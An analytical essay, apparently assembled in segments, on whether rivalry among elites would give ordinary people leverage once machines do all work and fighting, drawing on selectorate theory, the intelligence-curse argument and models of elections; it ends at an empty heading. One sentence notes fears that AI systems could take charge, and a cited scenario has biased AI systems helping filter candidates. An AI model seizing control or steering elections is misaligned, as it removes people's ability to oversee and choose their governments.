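# Elite Factionalism as a Source of Popular Leverage After Full Automation

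## The argument that leverage ends with labor, and the reply from elite rivalry

Elite factionalism is rivalry at the top of a society, such as between party leaders who want the same office, generals who distrust one another, or companies fighting over the same law. It can help everyone else, because a losing faction has a reason to look for allies outside the elite and must offer them something. Whether that would still happen if machines did all the work and all the fighting is a newer question, which writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have mostly raised in passing.

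The elite are the people who control productive assets, armed force or the offices of state, and factions are groups within the elite that compete for control. Popular leverage is the ability of ordinary people to win concessions by withholding something and so making rulers worse off. Concessions are transfers, services or rights that a faction gives in return for support. A family that lives well on a ruler's generosity but has nothing to withhold has no leverage. Full automation is an assumed condition in which machines controlled by a few people do all production and supply all armed force, so that neither needs mass human participation. This definition assumes that people control the machines, but some writers fear that AI systems would take charge, leaving no human factions for the public to play against each other.

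### What rulers have needed from ordinary people

Factory workers can halt production, truck drivers can halt a whole economy, police can stand aside and soldiers can mutiny. Borretti's essay on AI and political power, *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, treats these powers as a kind of veto, because even rich and well-armed rulers depend on work that other people can withdraw. People lose this veto if machines run the factories, drive the trucks and fight the wars.

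Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine treat this as a problem of incentives in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that powerful actors (states, corporations and other large organizations) care about ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money, usually as taxes or profits, and they affect whether the powerful stay powerful, through votes or a credible threat of revolt. A state that depends on taxing its citizens' output earns more when it builds schools, roads and reliable courts, and citizens who grow richer and better educated can then demand more. Drago and Laine see the same mechanism in the stock options and free laundry that technology companies gave to engineers they could not easily replace.

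Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any job a person can do, ends the state's financial dependence on workers. The state taxes AI companies instead, and spending on schools no longer pays for itself. Parents may still prefer human teachers, but their preference gives nobody in power a reason to fund schools. The argument is modeled on the rentier state, which lives mainly on income, such as oil revenue, that needs little work from its citizens. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil runs out, so an oil state has some reason to develop its people, and it still needs them to staff its ministries and army. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average revenue of states in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine say the curse has taken hold when that mix starts to resemble Saudi Arabia's, where oil brings in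 about 75%.

Drago and Laine argue that the threat of revolt weakens at the same time, because surveillance would spot most challengers early and autonomous drones would defeat the rest. The vote would remain as a source of leverage, and they think democracy is probably a precondition for escaping the intelligence curse. They grant that incentives don't settle everything, since cultures and institutions have great inertia, and they rest their case on the long run. In one of their examples, scarce bronze armed a small elite in chariots, then cheaper iron armed large infantries, and power and wealth spread more widely. Their evidence consists of analogies like this one, and Norway, which was already a working democracy when it found oil, is an awkward exception.

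*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper about how people could lose influence without a sudden takeover, looks more closely at the security forces. It distinguishes explicit controls on a state, such as elections, from the implicit control that comes from the state's reliance on human work. The paper argues that implicit control may matter more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a state without it. Reliance on human soldiers and police limits a government in two ways. The government cannot badly mistreat the population it recruits from, because its soldiers might overthrow it or let others do so, and individual soldiers and police officers can refuse an order. Judges and officials have a milder version of the same power, since they decide how to apply the law.

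Automation would increase the state's capacity while reducing its need for people. Elections might continue, but a government would risk less by ignoring them or rolling back civil liberties. Kulveit and colleagues add that a government that distributes AI-produced wealth in place of wages would gain economic leverage over its citizens, who used to have some over it. Their argument is conceptual and untested, though the dependence it starts from is clear enough.

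If rulers conceded rights because they needed people, the history of democracy ought to bear some trace of it. The review by von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams*, gathers the existing explanations of why elites ever shared power, and it sorts them into three groups:

- Equality: where the gap between rich and poor narrows, the rich have less to fear from voters who want redistribution. Capital that can move abroad also limits how heavily a majority can tax it.
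- War: rulers who needed mass armies found them easier to raise if they offered political rights, and European states passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars.
- Education: industrialists came to depend on skilled workers, so public schooling began to appeal to people who would otherwise have opposed paying for it.

Automation could concentrate capital, and it makes mass armies unnecessary and lowers the value of a schooled workforce. Elites would therefore have more to lose from democracy and much less to gain.

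How much this proves depends on a fourth explanation, fear of revolt, and von Knebel is not quite consistent about it. He cites Earl Grey, the British prime minister, who wanted electoral reform to prevent a revolution, but concludes that fear was probably not the driving force, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. If he is right, democracy came mostly from rulers' need for soldiers and workers, which automation removes. If fear mattered more than he allows, the outcome depends on who has weapons. He notes that autonomous weapons may spread to groups outside the state, which would leave rulers with a reason to appease the public. His review covers only transitions that rulers led or helped along, and he concedes that the samples are small. He also thinks that elites might maintain basic public services to secure their position, as Gulf monarchies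 do.

All these authors tend to describe the powerful as one party facing the public. Carvalho (2025) does the same in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, where he argues that once capital no longer depends on labor, elites will have an incentive to undo twentieth-century reforms and no incentive to support a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

### Full automation is a premise

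No country is near full automation in October 2026, and rulers still need most of what they needed from people. Kulveit and colleagues put labor's share of the US economy at about 60%, roughly where it has stood for over a century. Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* reports that taxes on employment supplied just over 67% of government revenue in the US in 2024 and 46% in the UK. Strikes also still work. Hollywood screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in 2023 after nearly five months, and US dockworkers won protection against fully automated equipment in 2024. In his 2026 review, von Knebel still counts human talent as a bottleneck in AI development and thinks drones are unlikely to replace all military personnel in the near term. Greater disruption is still a forecast. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has warned of 10–20% unemployment within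 five years, according to Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*. In *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar reports that leading AI researchers give even odds that all human tasks will be automated by 2047, but she allows that full automation may take a long time or never come. Partial automation may leave leverage largely intact. Borretti points to France, where services make up about 80% of the economy and strikes in the remaining fifth can still paralyze the country. Leverage might then survive until machines took over the last vital jobs, and vanish quickly afterwards. Borretti dislikes this argument of his because it is hard to falsify.

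### The reply: rivals will want the public on their side

People at the top rarely agree for long. Two companies, two parties, or a president and his generals may each want control, and the side with public support may win. Ordinary people would then have leverage even if no one needed them as workers or soldiers, because rival factions would compete for their support.

This reply is more often assumed than argued. The authors who come nearest to it have something else in view, or doubt it.

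Peter Turchin, who studies cycles of political instability, supplies the strongest part of the reply from elite rivalry. In *When A.I. Comes for the Elites*, he compares workers to horses, whose numbers in the US fell from 21 million to 3 million between 1900 and 1960 as engines replaced them. Horses had no social power, so their disappearance caused no political trouble. People do have some, but Turchin argues that the masses never make revolutions alone. Their discontent has to be organized by "counter-elites", ambitious and educated people whom the existing order has shut out. AI could create many of these, above all among lawyers, 44% of whose work could be automated according to one estimate he cites. A 2025 article in Small Wars Journal makes the related point that elites can generally manage popular discontent while they work together, and that the danger grows once they split.

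Both support the claim that popular anger has more effect when elites are divided, but neither shows that this would hold after full automation. Turchin does not assume full automation, and his counter-elites lead crowds that can still fight or vote. He gives revolution or civil war as the usual outcome, which is a poor substitute for concessions. When a reader asked him whether a reformer could still win power lawfully in the US, he pointed to the Progressive and New Deal eras and asked why it should not happen again.

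Hadshar, who works at the research organization Forethought, is hopeful partly because extreme concentration of power would hurt most of today's powerful people, who might lose out to their rivals. That gives them a motive to resist one another, but not necessarily to court the public. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, she described a bleak scenario in which rivals do court the public. Nobody has a job, elections continue, and the candidate who offers the nicest "material sops" wins. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and biased AI systems run by big technology companies help choose the candidates. People get richer from this competition, but the candidates compete only over handouts because they have all passed the same filter on everything else.

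Borretti thinks that if his argument is wrong, the most likely reason is that every actor has an incentive to keep the present system going. He gives this idea a few lines in a list.

Rivalry can also hurt the public. Drago and Laine expect several actors to hold AI power, since they think progress will be gradual and the first mover will not gain an unbeatable lead. Yet they do not conclude that rivals will compete for popular support. They warn that a state that taxes its AI companies to pay for a basic income could fall behind states that do not. The dispute depends mainly on whether public support helps a faction win. If it does, competition encourages concessions, but if machines decide the contest, factions have reason to cut concessions and spend the money on competing instead.

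Some current behavior fits the hopeful view that rival elites will compete for public support. Senator Josh Hawley has called for a ban on self-driving cars and trucks for the sake of working people, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published proposals for shorter working weeks and public wealth funds. But all three are addressing a public that still works, pays taxes and votes, so their conduct is weak evidence of how elites would treat a public that only votes.

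### Five conditions

For the reply to hold, five things must be true together.

1. Several factions survive. If one company, agency or ruler wins outright, nobody is left to bid against the winner. Hadshar describes how this could happen: a developer automates its own research, and its systems improve faster than anyone else can follow.
2. The factions do not settle among themselves. Rivals who can divide the gains by agreement, openly or tacitly, save the cost of courting anyone. Such collusion need not cover everything. Hadshar's candidates fight over handouts while the largest decisions stay off the table.
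3. The public holds something that tips the contest. Borretti reduces power to a formula: a group needs either violence or work to withhold, and it needs the ability to coordinate. Full automation takes away the work, and makes the violence hopeless. Defenders of the reply therefore have to name some other thing, such as votes, and show that a faction with it beats a faction without it. Selectorate theory, which asks how many supporters a ruler needs in order to stay in power, is one way to pose the problem.
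4. Real concessions are the cheapest way to get it. A faction that wants votes can pay for them, but it can also persuade, deceive or frighten people. AI lowers the cost of persuasion, and *Polarization by Design* (2025) models what elites who need a majority would do with that.
5. The concessions outlast the contest. A promise made to win support is easy to break once the winner no longer needs it, which political scientists call a commitment problem. Drago and Laine raise it against concessions that rulers make under threat of revolt, since such regimes "could always revert back to repression". Their own preference is to spread control of AI itself.

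The five conditions may be unlikely to hold together even if each looks likely on its own. If, for illustration, each had a four in five chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, all five would hold about one time in three. A defender who finds every step plausible therefore still needs to show that the conclusion is plausible.

The conditions also conflict with one another. A contest among a few evenly matched factions is most likely to last, but a few factions that expect to deal with each other for years are also well placed to strike a bargain among themselves. A close, bitter contest makes the public's support worth more, but it also gives each side more reason to cheat to win it. Once the rivalry ends, the factions lose their motive to keep the promises it led them to make.

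If a condition fails, ordinary people will not necessarily end up poor. Rulers may be generous, institutions may continue out of habit, and cheap public services may still be a sensible way to keep the peace. But in all these cases people live on what others choose to give them, and have no means of objecting if those others change their minds.

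## How many supporters a ruler needs, and who is left out

Public support can tip a contest for power only if one of the contenders needs it. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out selectorate theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The theory describes every government, democratic or not, by how many people have a say in choosing the leader and how many of them the leader needs to stay in power.

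### Four groups

Selectorate theory divides a country into four groups, each inside the one before. N is everyone who lives there. S, the selectorate, is the part of N with a real say in choosing the leader and some chance of becoming an essential supporter. W, the winning coalition, is the part of S whose support the leader must keep. L is the leader.

The sizes of W and S differ a lot between systems. A directly elected president needs about half the voters, so W is S/2. A prime minister in a British-style parliament needs half the districts and half the voters in each, so W is S/4, as Bueno de Mesquita and Smith point out in *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance* (2010). A junta may need only a handful of officers. The same terms fit a company. Harvard Growth Lab's talk on the theory, *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, counts shareholders as a selectorate.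 Customers are then like residents without a vote.

Leaders in the theory want first to stay in office, and then to control as much government money as they can. They reward supporters with private goods, such as contracts and well-paid posts, which only the coalition receives, and with public goods, such as clean air or national defense, which reach every resident. Private goods cost more as the coalition grows, because each new member needs a share, while a public good costs the same however many people enjoy it.

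Suppose a leader can spend 500 of her 1,000 annual budget either on a clean water supply worth 0.5 to each resident or on equal payments to her supporters. With 100 supporters, each payment is 5, ten times what the water is worth to each of them. With 1,000 supporters, the payment and the water are worth the same, and with more than 1,000, the water is worth more to them.

This calculation does not depend on the number of residents. In a country of 100,000 people, the water would be worth 50,000 in total, a hundred times its cost, but a leader with 100 supporters would still have no reason to supply it.

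### Why supporters stay loyal

To replace the leader, a rival has to win over at least one of her supporters. He can promise to spend the entire budget on his coalition in his first year, or 10 each if W is 100. But he cannot credibly promise to keep paying the same people. Once in office, he will want a coalition of the people he likes and trusts most, and a defector has only a W/S chance of being among them. The current leader has already chosen her favorites, so her supporters can expect to keep their places.

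Let z be the private reward that each supporter gets every year, and let d be the weight people give to next year's reward compared with this year's. If the leader provides only private goods, a supporter compares two sums:

- Staying loyal is worth z/(1 − d), the value of getting z this year and every year after.
- Defecting is worth 1,000/W this year, followed by a W/S chance of the usual reward, which adds (W/S) × dz/(1 − d).

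The supporter stays if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Rearranged, this means that the leader has to pay each supporter at least

z = (1,000/W) × (1 − d)/(1 − dW/S).

When W/S is low, a defector will probably lose everything after a year, so the leader can pay less. The table below applies the formula to a country of 100,000 residents, with d set at 0.5, the value Bueno de Mesquita and Smith use in their numerical examples. In the last row, the coalition is large enough to make the water supply worthwhile, and the formula applies to the remaining 500.

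| Selectorate (S) | Coalition (W) | Rival's best offer to each supporter | Leader pays each supporter | Leader keeps | Each resident outside the coalition gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 10 | 6.67 | 333 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 10 | 5.00 | 500 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 0.51 | 0.507 | 167 | 0.5 |

The published model adds diminishing satisfaction from extra rewards and higher tax revenue from public goods, but loyalty works the same way.

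Supporters can fear much worse from exclusion than a lost salary. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (2008), Bueno de Mesquita and Smith describe a meeting that Saddam Hussein called six days after he became president of Iraq in July 1979. He announced a plot, probably invented, and read out the names of 68 supposed members. Guards escorted out those who were reluctant to leave, and the regime later executed 22 of the people named. Those who were allowed to stay cheered him.

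### What outsiders can expect

Residents outside the selectorate get only public goods. The same is true of selectorate members outside the coalition, but they have some chance of joining a later one. Everyone outside the coalition therefore depends on whether the leader's supporters want something that cannot be kept from other people.

Automation could raise or lower the number of supporters at which a leader provides public goods. If machines cut the cost of the water supply from 500 to 50, a leader with just over 100 supporters would find it worth providing. Cheap production would then help people whom nobody needs. But supporters who could buy their own water purifiers and robot guards would care less about public water and public order. If the water supply still cost 500 and were worth only 0.1 to each supporter, a leader would need more than 5,000 supporters to find it worth providing.

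A challenger who competes under the existing rules needs a coalition of size W drawn from the selectorate, and he wins by detaching one of the incumbent's supporters. People outside the selectorate have no say in the choice, so he gains nothing from their support.

A rival might do better by changing the rules to bring in outsiders. In the table, a leader who needs 100 supporters out of 200 keeps 333 a year, while one who needs half of the whole population keeps 167. The rival would therefore make the change only if it more than doubled his chance of winning. A general who expects to take over next year has no reason to do this, but a politician with no hope under the present rules gives up almost nothing by it. Rival elites have sometimes extended the vote in roughly these circumstances.

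This assumes that the outsiders' support would improve his chances. Even if it did, he would keep more money after winning by going back to a coalition of 100.

### Why the vote may not give leverage

The challenger can also include people at less expense by admitting them to the selectorate without enlarging the coalition. In the first two rows of the table, when the selectorate grows from 200 to 100,000, the leader keeps 500 instead of 333, and each supporter gets 5 instead of 6.67. The new members get nothing, but existing supporters become more afraid to defect because the new members could replace them.

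Bueno de Mesquita and Smith conclude that leaders prefer a large selectorate and a small coalition, so a wide franchise is weak evidence of popular leverage. Supporters want a small selectorate so that they are hard to replace, and everyone else wants a large coalition. The Soviet Union is a standard example of a large selectorate with a small coalition. Abolishing the aristocracy made almost anyone eligible for high office, so Stalin's subordinates knew that he could replace any of them.

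In the 2010 article, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith check this against records of when leaders took and lost office. Leaders with larger selectorates survived longer. After five years, a small-coalition leader's risk of removal was less than a sixth of its first-month level, because supporters by then knew whether they belonged to the inner circle. For large-coalition leaders, the risk fell by only 4%, too little to distinguish from chance.

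Honest elections reduce the problem but don't remove it. In a British-style two-party parliament, a coalition of S/4 is enough. With three evenly matched parties, a party could win with a little over a third of the vote in half the districts, or about a sixth of the voters. *Building Blocks of Politics*, an online overview of the theory, says such systems need a coalition of a quarter of the selectorate or less.

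Hadshar's scenario, in which jobless voters choose among candidates who have all passed the same filter, is harder to classify. The voters decide which candidate wins, so the coalition is large on handouts. On foreign policy and investment, the essential supporters are the people who control the filter. Voters have leverage only on issues where losing their votes would remove the leader from office.

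Large coalitions have some protection against shrinking. In a numerical example with 10,000 residents, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith find that supporters become worse off as the coalition grows to 377 members, because each gets a smaller share of private goods. Beyond that point they gain from growth, because a leader whose supporters can defect at little risk has to spend more to keep them. Members of a large coalition therefore have a reason to resist a purge even if they expect to survive it.

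### Revolt, and revenue that needs no labor

The 2008 paper adds the possibility that people with no say in choosing the leader try to overthrow the system. A revolutionary promises a new government with a coalition of half the population, and residents decide whether to join him. They weigh what they might gain against what they have now, the sacrifices of rebelling, and the chance of failure.

Public goods make people more content, but some of them, such as a free press and freedom of assembly, also make a revolt easier to organize. When the coalition is tiny, people are dissatisfied but cannot coordinate, while under a large coalition they could coordinate but have little reason to. Revolt is a danger at the sizes in between, which in the example with 10,000 residents are coalitions of 39 to 662 members.

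A ruler in that range can provide more public goods to buy off the rebels, or restrict the freedoms that help them organize. In the example, leaders with up to 494 supporters restrict those freedoms, and leaders with a larger number of supporters provide more public goods.

Restricting people's ability to travel, meet and get reliable information usually reduces government revenue. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith write this revenue as R + N × r × f(g). R is income that needs little work from citizens, such as oil revenue or foreign aid. The rest is tax, which N residents pay at a rate r on what each produces, f(g). This output rises with the supply of public goods g. Restricted people produce less, so tax revenue falls, but R does not. Restriction also makes supporters more loyal, because private rewards become a larger part of what they would lose.

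R also makes control of the state more valuable. In a small-coalition country most residents see little of the money, so they have more to gain from a revolt and the ruler has more reason to prevent one. Full automation would make nearly all revenue resemble R, because the output of machines would not depend on whether ordinary people had access to a free press. This argument adds the threat of revolt to the mechanism behind the intelligence curse.

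The 2008 paper also tests the argument on historical data. The authors measured unrest by whether demonstrations, riots, general strikes, assassination attempts and revolutions had increased over the previous five years. They then looked at what happened over the next five, using two outcomes:

- An index of the public goods that help people organize covers 108 countries from 1972 to 1994. It combines a civil liberties score, the number of radios, the number of general strikes, and whether the government reported its tax revenue.
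- A coalition score from 0 to 1 covers 134 countries from 1962 to 1999.

In countries with the smallest coalitions and rising unrest, extra oil or aid revenue worth 10% of GDP was associated with a fall of about a fifth of a standard deviation in the public goods index. Extra oil revenue of that size was also associated with a drop of about 0.02 in the coalition score. The score moves in steps of 0.25, so this small drop amounts to roughly one country in twelve falling by one step. In large-coalition countries, neither oil nor aid reduced these public goods.

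The results for oil are firmer than those for aid. In small-coalition countries, aid's effect on institutions is statistically significant with one measure of institutions but not the other. Even for oil, the results don't fully fit the theory. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expected little effect when unrest was falling, but the estimated effect of oil on public goods was, if anything, larger in those years. Perhaps oil-rich rulers restrict freedoms routinely. The measures are also rough. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call their gauge of revolutionary threat primitive, and general strikes count as a sign of both unrest and freedom.

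In the 2010 article, extra non-tax revenue worth 10% of GDP cut a small-coalition leader's risk of removal by about half, and oil revenue of the same size cut it by about 20%. Neither estimate was statistically significant when oil and aid were in the same model. The article also reports that a one-step improvement in press freedom raised protest in small-coalition countries slightly more than a serious earthquake did, so a ruler who wants to avoid protest has good reason to control the press.

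They cite four African countries in crisis as examples. International lenders withdrew support from Benin and Zambia, which helped push both toward democracy. French money let the governments of Cameroon and Côte d'Ivoire survive without reform.

Revenue that didn't depend on labor did no detectable harm where coalitions were already large, which is encouraging for a democracy on the way to full automation. Norway, the awkward exception to the intelligence curse, fits this pattern. But the large-coalition countries in these samples still needed their citizens as workers and soldiers.

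### Threats from crowds and from insiders

Leaders are much more likely to lose power to their own supporters than to a popular uprising. *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) examines how leaders respond to each danger. The study uses about 7,500 yearly observations from 164 countries to estimate the risk of a revolution and of a coup from conditions such as protest, economic growth, and the leader's health and time in office. It then uses those risks to predict how the coalition changes from the year before each observation to two years after it.

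Leaders tended to widen the coalition where the risk of revolution was higher and to purge it where the risk of a coup was higher. In the main model, a ten-percentage-point rise in revolution risk was associated with an increase of about 0.014 in the coalition score, and the same rise in coup risk with a decrease of about 0.037.

Rivalry within the elite, taken alone, tends to shrink the ruling coalition, which counts against the idea that such rivalry will protect the public. The coalition widens when the ruler is more afraid of a popular uprising, and full automation would reduce that threat while leaving the threat from insiders. The study leaves some doubt, because when both threats are high it is hard to predict whether the coalition will grow or shrink.

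The two threats are also connected. A revolt has little chance unless the coalition at least stands aside, since the coalition commands the armed forces. A split in the coalition can therefore give protesters an opening they could not create themselves. Insiders can also use protests to replace a ruler, as in Algeria and Sudan in 2019, when members of the ruling coalition removed Abdelaziz Bouteflika and Omar al-Bashir after weeks of demonstrations. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith interpret both removals as a way for the coalition to calm the protests while keeping its access to power.

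The statistical models behind the risk estimates explain less than 10% of the variation in revolutions and coups, leaving aside fixed differences between countries. A poor fit was expected, on the reasoning that leaders act early against threats anyone can see coming. That reasoning is plausible, but it means that failing to predict revolutions hardly counts against the theory. The models also leave out oil and aid, so they can't show whether a ruler with plenty of revenue that doesn't depend on labor would give way to a crowd. The 2008 results suggest that a ruler with a small coalition usually would not.

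### The dispute over the evidence

The most damaging criticism concerns the statistics in the 2003 book. Coalition size (W) and democracy have a correlation of 0.8, so the book had to show that W matters even after allowing for democracy. It controlled only for the part of democracy that W and S could not account for, rather than for democracy itself. Clarke and Stone's *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2008) proved that this gives the same estimate for W as leaving democracy out, because the method attributes to W everything that W and democracy have in common.

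The error can be large. If b is the true effect of W, c is the effect of democracy, and democracy rises by m for each unit of W, the method gives b + mc as the effect of W. The book had used this method for national income as well as democracy. For national savings, democracy added 1.01 × −7.74, or about −7.8, to the estimate, and income added 3.69 × 6.24, or about 23. The reported effect of W was therefore about 15.2 too high, at 12.64 instead of −2.58.

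Clarke and Stone redid 70 estimates this way. Twenty-eight lost statistical significance, and five stayed significant but changed sign. The original method had exaggerated the effect in 64 of the 70. The book had credited the largest coalitions with nearly 13.5 more years of life expectancy than the smallest, more than four times the corrected figure. A few results, including those for trade and the number of doctors, became stronger.

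Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who developed the theory, replied in the same issue of the journal with *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008). They accepted the criticism of the method but maintained that coalition size does predict public and private goods, and they offered new tests that control for the other elements of democracy. Any claim about how much a larger coalition improves people's lives depends on the disputed estimates, but the argument about incentives does not.

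This criticism applies less to the 2008 study of oil and unrest, because Bueno de Mesquita and Smith ran the tests once with W and once with a standard index of democracy instead, and got similar results for public goods. The similar results make the finding about oil more credible, but they also leave open whether coalition size or some other feature of democracy protects the public.

Gallagher and Hanson, in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* (2015), object to the theory's use in autocracies. They argue that S and W have little clear meaning where no formal institutions govern how one leader replaces another, and that the measures of both are flawed. They also argue that the 2003 version makes overly restrictive assumptions. Its data allowed only five values for W and three for S.

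The 2022 study partly addresses the complaint about measurement by scoring W on a continuous scale. The scale combines expert ratings of how independent election monitors and opposition parties are, how hard it is to form a party, and whether succession is closed to outsiders. These ratings describe how open the competition for power is, not how many people a ruler depends on. That number is hard to count even now, when those people are generals and party bosses. In a fully automated state, they might be the few who control the machines, and a country with free parties and well-monitored elections could score highly even if its leader answered mainly to those few.

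## What the public could still offer a faction

A challenger gains from bringing outsiders into politics only if their support improves his chances of winning. Full automation removes the kinds of support that used to matter most. Whatever ordinary people have left gives them leverage over a faction only if it passes a four-part test:

1. It helps the faction win.
2. Machines cannot supply it more cheaply.
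3. Its holders can withhold it.
4. The faction cannot simply take it.

A farmer who owns the only well on an army's route has something the army needs, but soldiers can seize the well. A guide who knows the only path over the mountains has more leverage, because the army needs his cooperation until it gets a satellite map.

### What soldiers had

For about a century, ordinary soldiers passed the whole test. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) studied thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 and traced the rise of mass armies to the railroad. Earlier armies were hard to supply, so they mostly lived off the land they crossed, which limited their size. A working-paper version of the study notes that Napoleon's armies moved fast partly because they would have starved if they had stayed put. Railroads made it possible to feed and arm millions of soldiers,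 and a government that wanted a tenth of its population in uniform had to recruit from a broad section of society.

The working paper compares the size of armies before and after three dates. Armies grew sharply after 1859, when railroads first played a major part in a war, and shrank after 1970, as cruise missiles made precise strikes from a distance possible. They did not grow measurably after 1789, although many scholars credit the French Revolution with creating the mass army. The evidence that railroads changed the size of armies is stronger than the evidence that missiles did. Governments rarely laid extra track because they expected a war, so railroads probably caused armies to grow. But the countries that bought missiles may have been those that already wanted smaller armies.

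A government can conscript people, but it can't easily make them fight well. Ticchi and Vindigni argue in *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008) that a mass army is effective only if conscripts make an effort, so a ruling oligarchy may promise them a share of its income in return for good service. In von Knebel's summary of the argument, the right to vote was the most credible way to make that promise. The theory fits the timing of European suffrage laws, but the railroad data concern only the size of armies.

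Once machines do the fighting, a faction has little need for members of the public as soldiers. So far, political rights have survived the shrinking of armies. Fearon (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, reports that democracies rose from about a third of the world's countries to almost half between 1989 and 1992, some two decades after mass armies began to decline. Those countries still needed workers, so their experience is a poor guide to what happens when rulers need neither soldiers nor workers.

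### Votes as a reading of strength

The vote is the most obvious thing people would keep. It is valuable to a faction only if its rivals respect the result, and political scientists disagree about why people with weapons obey election results.

In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, Przeworski (1999) compares voting to flexing muscles. If all citizens are equally strong, or equally well armed, the larger side would probably win a fight, so a vote gives everyone "a reading of chances in the eventual war". The losers learn that a rebellion would probably fail, and the winners learn how much resistance they would meet if they took too much or canceled the next election. He quotes the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, who thought societies adopted majority rule to place authority where the force was.

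Przeworski concedes that this reading fails once war becomes professional and technical. Winning twice as many votes doesn't show that a side has more drones. He thinks votes still reveal what people care about, and therefore who would mutiny and over what, which dictators need secret police to find out. *Voting as a Credible Threat*, a paper on elections held under the threat of civil war, argues that voting and volunteering for combat are both irrational for any one individual, so people who vote are unusually likely to volunteer. Both arguments assume that people willing to fight can do damage. Against automated forces they couldn't, so a good estimate of who might rebel would mainly help the police.

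Fearon's theory also depends on rebellion, but it better explains what elections add. In his model, a ruler divides a fixed budget each year between the citizens and herself. Protesting hurts those who do it, but the ruler loses power if enough citizens join in. If citizens could see what everyone received, the threat of protest would be enough to stop her from cheating them. But most people know little beyond their own share, and one cheated person can't start a revolt. Elections help because everyone notices if the ruler cancels one, so people know when to protest together. The results also pool what individual voters know about her performance.

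Citizens in this model can win at most a fraction d of the budget, where d is again the weight people give to next year compared with this year. If they demanded more, the ruler would do better to take everything at once and lose office. With a budget of 1,000 and d at 0.5, the limit is 500. If deposing the ruler takes a mass protest, she may have to spread the 500 widely. If the ten people who control the machines can depose her on their own, they can claim 50 each, and she has no reason to give anyone else anything. Fearon makes a similar point about countries where small groups can seize power in a coup. If nobody could depose her, she would keep all 1,000.

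### Votes as a tie-breaker

Rival factions may still find elections useful even when voters pose no threat to them. Przeworski imagines a country that chooses its government by tossing a coin. The losing side may accept the result if it expects to win often enough later, and the winner may agree to toss again because refusing would mean a fight.

Fearon turns this into a formula. Let p be a faction's chance of winning an election, q its chance of winning a fight, and a the share of the country's wealth that a fight would destroy. With two factions, both prefer elections if

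(1 − a)q ≤ p ≤ (1 − a)q + a.

Suppose that one faction controls most of the drones and would win a fight four times out of five. If a fight would destroy 30% of the wealth, both factions would accept elections in which the stronger one had between a 56% and 86% chance of winning. If precise weapons cut the damage to 10%, the range would narrow to between 72% and 82%, and elections would survive only if the stronger faction's chance of winning the vote stayed close to its chance of winning the fight. Elections are therefore easier to sustain when a war would do more damage to both sides.

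A faction that needs a few more percent of the vote has a reason to offer voters something, because candidates can influence how people vote. Voters would gain nothing if elections only settled disputes between factions at random. Przeworski points out that a government chosen by lottery has no electoral reason to behave well. But having to make offers to voters could put factions off elections. Fearon argues that rivals who only wanted to share power would do better with a lottery weighted by their military strength or an agreed division of the spoils.

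Bidner, Francois and Trebbi (2015), in *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy*, explain why voters might be hard to replace. In their model, citizens pose no threat, elections bring no redistribution, and nothing forces a defeated leader to leave. Leaders fear a coup by insiders. They can't simply buy the insiders off, because some benefits of being leader can't be divided, so they offer them a chance at the top job through elections. A leader who ignores a defeat can stay, but voters will never re-elect him, so he can no longer use elections to share power and faces a greater risk of a coup.

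If insiders tossed a coin instead of holding an election, they would have to punish anyone who ignored the result by giving up an arrangement that benefits them all, and they would be tempted to forgive him and start again. Voters don't face this temptation, because they only have to believe that ignoring an election result reveals something bad about a leader, and to care about it slightly.

Voters in this model get nothing in return for doing something for the elite that a coin toss can't. Bidner and colleagues think many real countries resemble the model. They report that 38 of 47 countries in sub-Saharan Africa held competitive elections between 1990 and 1994, up from 9 in the second half of the 1980s, yet 37 of the 47 were still not full democracies. They also acknowledge that real voters judge leaders on much more than whether they respect election results, which leaves some room for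 concessions.

The model gives little reason to expect new elections in a fully automated country. In it, leaders turn to elections when they run short of money to share with insiders, which Bidner and colleagues link to evidence that oil wealth holds democracy back. A leader with plenty of revenue from machines could keep paying insiders without holding elections.

Existing elections may be sturdier. In Przeworski's data, which end in the 1990s, no democracy had fallen in a country with an income per person above $6,055, the level of Argentina in 1976. But most of those rich countries had grown rich through their people's work, so wealth from machines might not protect elections in the same way. Borretti imagines a future in which the system carries on, and he compares the public's position in it to that of retired people in Western countries. They have no jobs but a great deal of political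 power, because the people with the jobs and the guns don't want chaos. Retired people are probably the best current example of voters whom rulers court without needing their work, though they have working relatives and most once paid taxes.

Acceptance of election results can also break down. Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses* (2023) describes how this happens in the United States. If one party claims that an election was a fraud, its opponents begin to suspect that it would rig the next one and become less willing to follow the rules, which confirms the first party's fears. Przeworski adds that democracies are more likely to fall when one party holds over two-thirds of the seats in the legislature, so elections are safest where parties face real competition.

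Votes do fairly well on the four-part test. They decide who wins where factions accept the count, and voters can give them to someone else. The greatest danger is that a faction will take them. Fearon considers subtle fraud the weak point of his theory. A ruler can bar one opponent, buy up one broadcaster and pad the count in a few districts, and no single step is blatant enough to set off protests. A faction could also use cheap persuasion to win votes without conceding anything.

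### Disruption and sabotage

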